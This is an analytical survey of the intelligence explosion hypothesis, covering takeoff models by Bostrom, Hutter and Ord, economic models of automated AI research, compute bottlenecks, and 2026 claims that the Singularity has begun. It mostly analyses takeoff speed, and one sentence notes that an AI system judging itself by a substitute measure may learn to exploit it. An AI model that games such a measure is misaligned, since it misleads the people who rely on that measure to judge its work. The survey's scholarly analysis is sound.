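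The same difficulty affects the main evidence that Chalmers gave for proportionality. He observed that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single example from the earliest days of computing, when plenty of easy discoveries remained, so it cannot show what would happen after many rounds of improvement. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing without being able to design a computer. It is also unclear whether the difference in design ability was small, or whether Turing's machines could design anything at all. Thorstad is right that the example provides very little evidence about much later generations of machines, although it does show that talent matters in a young field.

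### Bostrom's takeoff model

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom tried to say how quickly the explosion might go. He expected machines to pass from roughly human intelligence to far beyond it within minutes, hours or days, or else within months or years. His model divides the effort that goes into improving the machine by the difficulty of improving it:

rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance

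Optimization power is the amount of design work, adjusted for its quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that work it takes to raise intelligence by one unit. If the machine's own contribution grows in proportion to its intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, its intelligence grows exponentially. Bostrom also considered the case where recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so that a machine twice as intelligent takes half as much work to improve by one more unit.

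His illustration begins when the machine contributes as much design work as its human makers, who keep up their own efforts. Up to then, human work alone has doubled the machine's capacity every 18 months. If I is the machine's capacity, with I = 1 at the start, and t is the time in months, then

dI/dt = (ln 2 / 18) × (1 + I) × I

In the brackets, the 1 stands for the people and the I for the machine. The last I comes from falling recalcitrance. Capacity doubles after 7.5 months, reaches ten times its starting level after about 15.5 months and a thousand times after 17.9, and becomes infinite at 18. It becomes infinite because I is multiplied by itself, as the population was in von Foerster's equation.

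Bostrom used Moore's law to argue that recalcitrance falls. If constant effort had doubled the capacity of computers every 18 months, each additional unit of capacity must have taken less work than the last. Thorstad replies that effort rose eighteenfold and that capacity is not the same as intelligence. He concludes that recalcitrance has been rising, in which case Bostrom's model does not produce even exponential growth.

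The eighteenfold rise weakens the model less than Thorstad suggests. It is a rise in the effort needed for each doubling of chip density, whereas Bostrom's recalcitrance is the effort needed for each additional unit. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies density about three million times, so the effort per unit fell by a factor of more than 100,000 even though the effort per doubling rose. If recalcitrance falls at this rate, which is slightly slower than Bostrom assumes, his equation still reaches infinity, but after about 23 months instead of 18.

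Thorstad's other correction is much more damaging. If every doubling of hardware adds only a fixed amount of intelligence, each further unit of intelligence takes twice as much hardware as the last, so recalcitrance rises steeply and the model no longer produces an explosion. Bostrom's dates therefore depend on the assumption that a machine with twice the capacity does twice as much useful design work, which the history of chips cannot establish.

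Bostrom gave other reasons to expect low recalcitrance. An emulated brain might be easy to speed up soon after its creation, a machine might absorb the contents of the Library of Congress, and better hardware would let many more copies run. Thorstad finds these events plausible but sees no reason why they would lead to superintelligence. Humanity already has the Library of Congress, and Bostrom himself expected improvements to emulations to reach diminishing returns. Bostrom also suggested that one clever software insight might be enough. That is possible, but Thorstad thinks it merely restates the hope for an explosion.

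### What it would mean for intelligence to explode

Marcus Hutter, who works on mathematical theories of AI, argued in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) that an explosion of speed is not necessarily an explosion of intelligence. He imagined a computer-generated world whose inhabitants are themselves programs. If someone doubled the speed of the entire world, the inhabitants would notice nothing, except perhaps that events outside seemed to slow down. If the speed rose hyperbolically, they could live through an endless future before a fixed date in the outside world. People outside would see them accelerate until their activity became incomprehensible, even though nobody inside need have become more intelligent.

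Speed still has some connection with intelligence. A person with more time to think usually makes better decisions, though there may be a limit to what they can work out from a fixed amount of information. Running more programs at once may help a society invent things faster, as larger populations did in Kremer's theory, without making any individual more intelligent.

Hutter then asked whether intelligence has a maximum. In noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) it does, since a player who never loses cannot improve. Chess also has a perfect strategy, though no practical computer could find it by searching every possible game to the end. For the world in general, Hutter used the definition of intelligence he had developed with Shane Legg, which is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula gives every agent a score between zero and one. The highest score belongs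 to AIXI, a theoretical agent that no real computer can run, so real machines could come ever closer to its score without reaching it.

Hutter showed that even if intelligence has a maximum, whether it explodes can depend on the scale used to measure it. If a chess program's intelligence, I, rises steadily from 0 to 1 (perfect play) between time 0 and time 1, there is no explosion. Measured as 1/(1 − I), the same program's intelligence goes to infinity at time 1. Hutter thought the first scale more natural for chess. In a competitive society, however, a tiny advantage might decide who wins everything, so a small rise in score could have enormous effects. He doubted that people are already close to the maximum, though he could not rule it out.

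An infinity in a graph of intelligence may thus come entirely from the choice of units. The effects of intelligence are easier to compare, such as how quickly AI research advances or how many unsolved problems a system can solve. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers, used one such effect, the speed of technological progress. The survey asked about the argument for a feedback loop in which AI does nearly all research and development and technological progress becomes more than ten times faster in under five years. The median answer was a 41 to 60 percent chance that the argument is broadly correct, the same as in two earlier surveys, the first in 2016.

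### Which premises survive

The equivalence premise withstands the objections, and Thorstad does not need to deny it. The extension premise also holds for AI that people create by programming or machine learning, because engineers can keep improving those methods whether or not a machine can yet improve the methods used to make it. The claim that amplification can continue without limit is much less well supported. Nobody has shown that gains would stay proportionate over dozens of generations, and Chalmers's best direct evidence was a single comparison with Turing.

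But amplification can fall well short of Chalmers's version and still matter. If gains halve with each generation, the total depends heavily on the size of the first gain. A first gain of 10 percent leads to a total rise of 21 percent, while a first gain of 100 percent leads to an almost fivefold rise. If the generations are short, most of that larger rise could arrive before anyone had adjusted to the first doubling. This case does not require any law of growth to hold for long, and its diminishing returns are as severe as those in the example that Chalmers offered his critics.

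Some recent defenders hold this more modest position. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* describes the most extreme takeoffs as highly improbable, but finds it credible that self-improvement could quickly change AI systems enough to affect safety. In *Rebooting the Singularity*, a lecture at Syracuse University, Kirk-Giannini (2026) likewise separated weak and strong versions of the hypothesis. He considered the weak version nearly as worrying for AI safety and much easier to defend, though he also thought the evidence made strong growth plausible. Thorstad's best arguments concern what happens after many rounds of improvement, so they mostly do not apply to the weak version. The likelihood of the weak version depends on how much the first few generations gain and how long each takes.

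## Mathematical models of AI that speeds up its own development

Ray Solomonoff's speed explosion, which dates from 1985, is a simple model built from two numbers, the gain from each generation of computers and the time that generation takes. Speed doubles with every generation and the time halves, so an endless series of doublings takes only four years:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4

According to Ord's history of these models, the roboticist Hans Moravec later found that computer speed does not have to double with each generation for the total time to be finite. If the tenth generation of machines is only ten times as fast as the first, the twentieth twenty times as fast, and so on, the first four generations take 2, 1, 0.67 and 0.5 years, and the total grows without limit as generations are added. If the tenth is instead a hundred times as fast and the twentieth four hundred times, the first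 four take 2, 0.5, 0.22 and 0.125 years, and infinitely many generations take about 3.3 years in total.

Solomonoff's model assumes each doubling takes the same amount of work, although chips have become much harder to improve. It also allows no extra time for building new chip factories. Later models account for the rising difficulty better than for the construction time.

### One equation for slow and fast growth

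Researchers now usually describe the loop with the equation

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is some measure of how capable an AI system is, k sets the overall pace, and r is the strength of the feedback. If r is 0, capability has no effect on its own growth. If r is 1, a system that is twice as capable improves twice as fast, and if r is 2, it improves four times as fast. In every row of this table, A starts at 1 and initially grows at a rate of 1 per year.

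| r | Kind of growth | Reaches 10 | Reaches 1,000 | Reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | slower than linear | 49.5 years | 500,000 years | never |
| 0 | linear | 9 years | 999 years | never |
| 0.5 | quadratic | 4.3 years | 61 years | never |
| 1 | exponential | 2.3 years | 6.9 years | never |
| 1.5 | hyperbolic | 1.37 years | 1.94 years | 2 years |
| 2 | hyperbolic | 0.9 years | 0.999 years | 1 year |

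Any value of r between 0 and 1 gives growth faster than linear but slower than exponential. Any value above 1, even 1.01, gives hyperbolic growth and a mathematical singularity. Von Foerster's population equation is the case where r is 2.

To estimate r for AI research, economists start from a theory that Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain why ever more researchers are needed to keep technology growing at a steady rate. Its central equation is

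dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A now stands for the level of technology, L for the number of researchers and δ for how productive each one is. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for researchers duplicating one another's work, which economists call "stepping on toes". If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.5, it makes progress only 1.4 times as fast. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1 and the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of A takes twice as long as the one before.

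With a fixed number of human researchers, percentage growth slows down whenever β is above zero. But suppose that AI does all the research and that A measures how efficiently the software runs. Twice the efficiency then means twice as many artificial researchers on the same chips. If C is the computing power available, L = CA, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If C is fixed, this reduces to the standard equation with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, because the extra researchers then speed up the work more than the growing difficulty slows it.

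Suppose λ is 0.6 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year. Ideas get harder to find whether β is 0.4 or 0.9. At 0.4, r is 1.2 and each doubling still takes about 13 percent less time than the last. Ten doublings take 5.8 years, and the formula gives infinite efficiency after 7.7 years. At 0.9, r is 0.7 and each doubling takes 23 percent longer than the last, so ten doublings take 30 years.

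Ord points out that this is a model of a "labour explosion", because the AI workforce grows but its members don't become more intelligent. He regards it as a lower bound, since the AIs could also work on increasing their own intelligence. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes both kinds of progress. In its model, better technology increases the amount of AI research each unit of computing power can do and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. The tasks depend on one another, so while some still need people, running more copies of the same AI helps less and less.

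### Growth that never reaches infinity

In the standard equation, growth that is faster than exponential always reaches infinity. Ord wanted to know whether this comes from the feedback itself or from the choice of formula. He therefore let the speed of improvement be any function of capability, f(A), as long as it always stays above zero. At speed f(A), a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the whole climb from the starting level, A₀, to infinity takes

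t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

If this total is finite, there is a mathematical singularity at time t*. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. The total is 1 when f(A) = A² and A starts at 1, but it is infinite when f(A) = A, which gives exponential growth.

A function between these two, f(A) = A log A, gives a different result. The growth rate, log A, keeps rising, so growth is faster than exponential, but the total time is still infinite. The solution is a double exponential:

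A = A₀^(e^t)

Starting from 10, A reaches 100, then 10,000, then 100 million, at equal intervals of about 0.7 time units. The number of zeros doubles each time, but A is always finite, which is why Ray Kurzweil prefers this curve. It could describe a research community in which A is the number of researchers and each one's productivity grows in proportion to log A as they learn from one another. Ord concedes that a little duplication or difficulty would easily disrupt this pattern. If improvement were continuous, this kind of growth would be rare.

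### Why the generation time has to shrink towards zero

AI improves in steps rather than continuously, because researchers have to design a new system, train it and put it to work before it can help with the next one. Ord compares this with the howl of a microphone that picks up sound from its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, because the sound has to cross the gap each time. Those steps are too short to notice, but a step in AI development can take months.

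Suppose improvement follows the rule f(A) = A² but comes in yearly steps, so that each year A increases by its own square. Starting from 1, it goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. The continuous version reaches infinity after one year, when the stepwise version has only reached 2. The stepwise version still grows very fast, with an average doubling time of about 34 days during the fifth year. But it never reaches infinity, because only a finite number of steps come before any given date and each adds a finite amount.

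Doubling time is therefore not enough to identify a mathematical singularity when growth comes in steps. It can fall towards zero because each step brings a larger gain, even if every step takes a year. The number to watch is the generation time, which is how long one turn of the loop takes. Ord's theorem states that capability reaches infinity at a finite date if, and only if, two conditions hold:

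1. The generation times, T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + …, add up to a finite total.
2. Capability eventually passes every finite level as the loop repeats.

The proof covers three cases. If the generation times have no finite total, only finitely many generations occur before any given date, so capability is still finite on that date. If capability has a ceiling, even infinitely many generations cannot raise it above that ceiling. If the generation times have a finite total and capability has no ceiling, infinitely many generations occur before a fixed date, and capability passes every level by then.

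A process that fails either condition never reaches infinity, however well it meets the other. In one of Ord's examples, the nth turn takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. A never reaches infinity, because the times add up without limit. In another, the nth turn takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A, but A does reach infinity after about 100 years. Yet if both start with A at 1, the first process produces a number with 620 digits in just over two years, while the second reaches only about 70 after half a century. Whether a model has a mathematical singularity is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous or useful the growth would be along the way.

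The theorem shows how much a real singularity would require. Suppose the first turn takes six months and each turn is 10 percent shorter than the last. Infinitely many turns would then take five years, but the 51st would have to take less than a day and the 159th less than a second. Ord thinks it very unlikely that AI developers could shorten the whole loop indefinitely. A successor to today's chip-printing technology might take decades to develop, and a better way of training a model might take months. An AI agent can improve its own scaffold, the software that connects the model to its tools, in seconds, but the gains are limited while the model stays the same.

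For these reasons, Ord expects growth that is faster than exponential to stop short of a mathematical singularity. With steps of fixed length, growth is faster than exponential whenever the improvement per step rises more than in proportion to capability. To reach infinity, the steps must also shrink toward zero. Faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity, which was rare in the continuous equations, is therefore the usual result in a model with steps.

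### From human speed to machine speed

Ord uses this result to suggest how an intelligence explosion might unfold. At first, people do all the research and capability grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over more of the work, the generation time falls. If each turn of the loop still improves capability by the same percentage, growth becomes faster than exponential. Eventually some part of the loop can't be shortened, and growth becomes exponential again, but at machine speed. Finally, capability levels off as it approaches a limit.

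Suppose each cycle of AI development doubles capability. If a cycle takes a year, capability doubles every year. If automation shortens the cycle to a month and no further, capability multiplies by 4,096 every year. This growth would have no mathematical singularity, but people would have great difficulty keeping up.

The final plateau might be far below the highest possible intelligence. The best silicon chip may fall well short of what physics allows, and the best neural network may use its computing power far less efficiently than some undiscovered method. Developers may also lack the data to train certain skills. Ord therefore criticises people who assume that an intelligence explosion would end with a perfectly rational or all-knowing machine.

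His sequence depends on steady percentage gains, which nobody has shown would continue. If each turn added a fixed amount instead, growth would be linear once the generation time stopped falling. But even if automation only made progress ten times faster, without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring ten years' worth of new AI capabilities, which Ord considers fast enough to be dangerous.

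Outsiders would also find it hard to tell which phase AI had reached. A measure that grew by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next, 30 percent in the one after and so on would multiply about 310 times in a year but never reach infinity, though many people would take the first three months for the start of a hyperbola. Measurements over a limited period cannot show whether growth is hyperbolic, because that depends on how the curve continues. Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times, which would at least show whether the loop was still getting shorter.

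### When infinity only means perfect reliability

As with Hutter's chess program, a measure of AI can go to infinity without anything remarkable happening. Engineers often measure a machine's reliability by its mean time between failures. Similarly, an AI system that fails at one task in ten averages ten tasks per failure. If the failure rate falls to one in a hundred, the average rises to a hundred, and if the system stops failing, the average becomes infinite. Over the same period, its success rate has gone from 90 percent to 99 percent to 100 percent. The system has become fully reliable at those tasks, but it may be no better at anything else.

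Ord compares this with a confusion in the history of physics. The first mathematical description of a black hole, in 1916, contained infinities at the event horizon and at the centre. Physicists took decades to establish that the one at the horizon came only from the choice of coordinates, while the one at the centre appeared in any coordinates.

Ord's warning applies to one of the best-known measures of AI progress, the time horizon published by the testing organisation METR. It measures the length of the computer tasks that AI systems can complete, judged by how long the tasks take people. Ord argues that it behaves somewhat like a mean time between failures. A system with an infinite time horizon would perform perfectly on the kinds of task in METR's tests, but it could still lack creativity or learn slowly from experience, and another system might do much harder work with less computing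 power.

Changing the scale does not always remove an infinity. If capability goes to infinity on a given date, so does its logarithm. An infinity is misleading when one measure has a natural maximum, such as 100 percent, and the other has none.

### How fast software progress alone might go

Better software can speed up AI development much sooner than better chips can, so several researchers have asked what would happen if computing power stayed the same and only software improved. In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson studied this case in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* They found that AI software was probably improving faster than the research effort behind it was growing. In their model, software progress would therefore speed up once AI did all the research, and the first systems able to do so could produce far more advanced ones within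 months.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, added links between fields, so that progress in one makes research in another more productive. They also let a richer economy pay for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two effects together outweigh diminishing returns. In their simulation, AI takes over all software research but only 5 percent of the work in other fields, and the model still reaches a mathematical singularity within six years. That is possible so soon only if the loop keeps accelerating without limit, the assumption that Ord disputes.

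*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) makes a more modest calculation. Its co-authors include Davidson and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. It uses estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three fields of AI research, which average λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of software quality then makes progress 2^0.39, or about 1.3, times as fast, so the next doubling takes 76 percent as long. The paper assumes that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is how long better software has recently taken to double the efficiency of AI training. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as now, and a year's worth at today's pace would take about five weeks.

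The figure for λ looks odd because it implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas in Jones's theory it would make progress at most twice as fast. But this does not matter much, because lowering λ to 1 while keeping the ratio between λ and β the same delays the tenfold speed-up only from about 17 months to about 23.

The uncertainty in the ratio matters more, because progress accelerates only if λ divided by β is greater than 1. The central estimates for the three fields run from 1.2 to 1.9, but for two of them the 90 percent range extends well below 1, in one case to 0.38. Chan and colleagues also warn that computing power grew rapidly over the period the data cover. Some of the progress credited to better software may have come from bigger computers, in which case the true ratio is lower. But most estimates leave out improvements made after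 a model's initial training, so the true ratio could also be higher.

The time needed to train each new model could slow this growth. In this calculation, the ninth doubling takes about 16 days, and if the doublings continued in the same way, they would reach infinity after about 19 months. Yet Chan and colleagues note that training a leading model can take three months or more. To keep up the pace of the ninth doubling, each three-month training run would have to improve software quality about fiftyfold. Otherwise, developers would have to keep improving the same model without retraining it from scratch. Chan and colleagues consider this possible but say they have no direct evidence of how much training time would slow progress.

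The 17 months also start only when AI does all the research. Anthropic reported that in August 2026 AI completed 26 percent of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision, up from 1 percent in March. Humans still directed most of the work more closely.

### Could millions of artificial researchers work at once?

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can already generate about 10 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, a day. An AI system uses roughly 500,000 tokens to do a day's worth of research. If AI systems matched expert researchers and needed no more computing power than today's systems, OpenAI could run about 20 million of them. The estimate could be ten times too high or too low, but even 2 million would be far more than the few thousand human researchers at the leading companies.

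Very large numbers of researchers may not be able to work usefully on the same problem. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) objects that economists' models allow progress to be arbitrarily fast, given enough researchers. He gives the example of a robot factory, whose productivity no number of extra engineers could double in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. More engineers can run more tests at once, but a test that depends on the results of an earlier one has to wait for them.

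Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, therefore adds another quantity to the model, the technology for dividing up research and combining the results. If this technology improves as fast as the number of artificial researchers grows, the usual predictions hold. If it improves more slowly but still faster than technology in general, an explosion happens later. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate forever.

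Trammell still expects automation to cause a technological explosion, and artificial researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, since they can share notes and code without years of training. But nobody has measured how many could work together before they got in one another's way. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time, and seeing when extra agents stop helping. If that happens at a few thousand, having 20 million artificial researchers would matter much less.

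### The dispute over computing power

AI researchers also need computers to test their ideas. Better thinking can partly replace experiments, because a good researcher chooses tests carefully and learns a lot from small ones. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), to measure how easily thinking can replace computing power. If σ is above 1, extra thinking can make up for a shortage of computing power, but if σ is below 1, extra thinking soon becomes almost useless unless computing power grows too.

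The value of σ makes a large difference when the number of researchers grows but computing power does not. Suppose research starts with equal contributions from both. If σ is 2, then 10,000 times as many researchers provide about 2,550 times as much effective research. If σ is 0.5, even an infinite number of researchers can only double effective research.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the records of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to staff during those years, and the companies bought so much more of it per employee that σ came out at 2.58. At that value, extra thinking should be a good substitute for computing power, and an explosion driven by software alone is plausible.

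But the largest AI models were also growing. If ideas have to be tested at close to full size, each experiment needed more computing power every year, and experiments became more expensive relative to staff even as chips became cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this, they estimated σ at −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that thinking can't replace experiments at all. More efficient software would not help either, because it reduces the cost of experiments and of the largest training runs by the same proportion. The companies would use the savings to train larger models, and their experiments would have to grow to match.

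Neither estimate is strong. Companies do not publish how much computing power they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company in every year used one-third as much for research as for training, the ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of full-size experiments never changed, which could badly distort the second estimate. The first estimate uses better data, but allowing for the size of the largest models made a huge difference to the result, which should not have happened if the estimate were right.

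The dispute is therefore about whether small experiments can show what will work in large models. Chan and colleagues cite evidence on both sides. Researchers can already predict some results for larger models from very small ones. But the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains with a lot of computing power and fairly small ones with little, so researchers running only small tests might have undervalued it. AI systems may become better than people at these predictions, but no one has shown that they will become good enough to do without large experiments.

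Software progress may have to wait for more chips, though AI could help with those too. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the chance that different feedback loops would sustain accelerating progress. It gives about 50 percent for a loop in which AI improves only its software, 65 percent for one in which AI designs better chips, and 80 percent for one in which AI helps to produce more chips. These figures are subjective judgements. The loops with better odds are also slower, because manufacturing new chips and building the factories to make them can take years.

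## The 2026 declarations that the Singularity has begun

In 2026, several of the best-known people in technology announced that the Singularity had begun or was close, though they were mostly describing different things. AI has greatly sped up work in mathematics and programming, which supports the claim of a limited form of accelerating change. AI also does a growing share of AI research, as an intelligence explosion would require. But people still direct most of that research, and nobody has shown that each gain makes the next one come faster.

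### What the speakers meant

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, SpaceX and the AI company xAI, said on a podcast in January that "we have entered the technological singularity" (LaPresse, 2026). He compared it to an event horizon, a point of no return beyond which AI would surpass human intelligence and bring an era of abundance. Within a month he also saw the beginning of the Singularity in something much smaller, a social network for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own (Ma, 2026).

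In May, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, closed Google's annual developer conference by saying "We're at the foothills of the singularity". He told Semafor that to him the term means "the era that we're in". In a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published, he specified that he meant the era around the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do nearly any intellectual task a person can. He expected AGI in about 2030 and said that a lot more work remained.

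Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, went further in a podcast interview in July, saying "We are now, like, in the singularity" and "This is the moment" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*).

The narrowest claim came in August from Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe. In a letter to investors, they wrote that "we decided that January 1st marked the beginning of the singularity" and that the company had operated on that basis since (Stripe, 2026). They called the term "fuzzy", distanced themselves from "millenarian forecasts", and said the company had simply seen a large change in long-run trends, such as the number of new firms. Kahn quoted the letter as saying that the world had entered the Singularity, which presents a business assumption as a claim about history.

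Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the fullest case in October, in a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok. In *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) described the Singularity as a time when AI advances science and technology so quickly that people struggle to keep up, and said that 2026 had brought "convincing evidence that it has now begun". He quoted Vinge in support, but his definition is easier to satisfy than Vinge's because it doesn't require any machine to be more intelligent than people.

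In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that, as far as he knew, none of the executives had defined the term. This is a reasonable complaint about Altman, but Hassabis had explained in May what he meant, and Stripe and Clark also gave definitions. Marcus considered "foothills" a safer word.

### Altman's gentle version

Altman had already announced the Singularity a year earlier, writing in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". He expected the change to be gradual, with people amazed by each new AI ability before coming to take it for granted. He predicted that in the 2030s people would still love their families and swim in lakes, even as intelligence and energy became extremely abundant. He thought living through the Singularity would probably feel "impressive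 but manageable".

He based this on the shape of an exponential curve, which looks vertical when you look forward and flat when you look back. But the curve looks this way from every point, so its shape cannot explain why takeoff had started by June 2025 or why July 2026 was "the moment". The essay also allows for another kind of growth. Altman described AI's help with AI research as a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", and wrote that progress would be quite different if researchers could do a decade's work in a year or a month.

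Quiroz-Gutierrez also objects to the gentle version because, if the Singularity can begin while people remain in control and daily life seems normal, almost any new AI ability can count as a sign of it. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the essay was trying to reassure readers that everything would be fine, when he thought that by default it clearly would not be.

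### What the speakers stood to gain

All of these people lead companies that benefit when investors believe in rapid AI progress. Musk's January statement coincided with the closing of a $20 billion funding round for xAI. He also has a poor record of predicting such dates. In 2024 he predicted AGI by 2025, and when 2025 ended without it he moved the date to 2026 (Electrek, 2026).

Stripe's letter announced its largest acquisition, OpenRouter, which directs software developers' requests to different AI models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) put the price at more than $8 billion. The letter also cited the Singularity's unpredictability as a reason for Stripe to stay private. Clark spoke a month before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. Hassabis told his Stanford audience that some people in his position were "way too certain", and that the public might be picking up on ulterior motives such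 as raising money.

A company's commercial interest in a claim is a good reason to prefer evidence that outsiders can check, although it does not make the claim false. There is plenty of such evidence for mathematics, but much less for what happens inside AI laboratories.

### Faster discovery in mathematics

Clark's claim about discovery has the best support, mostly from mathematics. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). By July, Anthropic's model Fable had helped produce a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) noted that the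 counterexample is extremely quick to verify and that a brute-force search would be highly unlikely to find it.

In October, OpenAI released 722 AI-generated papers on more than 370 open problems, Kahn reported. Later that month it released a computer-checked proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the force that holds atomic nuclei together. Physicists had long used the theory without a proof that it makes mathematical sense in four dimensions, three of space and one of time. The AI proof established this for the pure theory, which leaves out matter. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November but complained, in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), that it did not properly credit the earlier human work it relies on.

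The proof settles half of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars. The other half, whether the theory's lightest particle must have a mass above zero, was still open in late November. A proof of another problem on the list, the Riemann hypothesis, also appeared that month and was produced with AI. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859, and it concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers.

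So many major results in one year amount to a real acceleration. They also fit the idea of change that outruns human understanding, since Kahn reports that mathematicians may need months or years to work through OpenAI's proofs. A computer can check some of these proofs much sooner, so people may know a theorem is true long before they understand why.

Other sciences may not follow mathematics at the same speed, because mathematicians need no laboratory and have strict rules for deciding whether a proof is correct. The Chinese business site 虎嗅网 argues in *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026) that most scientific breakthroughs have no such test, and that an AI system judging itself by a substitute measure may learn to exploit it. Clark's examples from biology include viruses that researchers designed with AI and drugs now in trials, but the trials have yet to show whether the drugs work. He also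 described AI systems that operate laboratory equipment remotely, which could shorten some experiments, but his statement that science as a whole will speed up remains a forecast.

### New firms and paid work

Stripe bases its claim on its own business figures. Its net revenue in the first half of 2026 was 41 percent higher than a year earlier. Stripe also told Kahn that new sign-ups had risen 50 percent, its largest increase ever, and that the number of companies incorporating through its Atlas service had more than doubled. The median business that joined in 2026 was earning 50 percent more than the median business that joined in 2025 had earned at the same stage.

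The letter concedes that innovative businesses are more likely to choose Stripe. This helps explain why its customers grow faster than the economy, but not, by itself, a sudden jump from one year to the next. A change in the mix of customers could explain the jump, and the share of Stripe's revenue from AI companies was more than doubling each year. National US figures show a smaller change. Kahn cites an analysis of Census Bureau data in which the number of one-person firms had risen 20 percent since 2025, while the formation of larger firms stayed roughly flat. AI tools may be letting people start businesses without hiring anyone, which is an important change but far from an economy that people cannot understand.

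Hassabis said he was always a little astounded when economists asked him where AI was showing up in GDP. He told them to expect ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed, which was a prediction, although they had asked about current output.

Clark's lecture also presented three scenarios from Anthropic's economists. According to 新智元's *Anthropic宣布奇点已至！SI或把美国GDP推上44万亿美元* (2026), AI would raise American output in 2030 by 1.6 percent, 8.3 percent or 32.4 percent above what it would otherwise have been. In the most extreme scenario, the economy would be growing by 15.4 percent a year around 2030 and would double in about five years. That growth rate is about half the one Erdil and Besiroglu considered. In a note that EconoTimes' *Anthropic's Clark Urges Governments to Prepare for AI-Driven Science* (2026) discusses alongside the lecture, IMF staff expect the gains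 to depend on infrastructure and on how widely people adopt AI.

AI has improved very quickly on tests of paid work, from a low starting point. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents' work on real freelance projects is judged at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2, still less than half, and about 21 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

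Epoch AI found a similar gap when it tested six recent models on its own work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). None of the models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task, though two of Anthropic's models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. An AI system with these weaknesses could speed up AI research by running experiments and writing code, but it would be poorly suited to deciding which experiments are worth doing.

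### How far AI is speeding up its own development

An intelligence explosion requires AI to speed up AI research. Google DeepMind reported in October that its progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

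虎嗅网 gives the figures behind the report. In September, AI made 91.3 percent of the code changes at DeepMind, but only 11.9 percent of the requests to add changes to the shared code went through with fewer than three rounds of human instruction. The other 88.1 percent needed people to set the direction, correct the work repeatedly or rewrite important parts. This category is broad and doesn't show how much human time each change took. A programmer who gives three short instructions may still finish far sooner than one who writes all the code.

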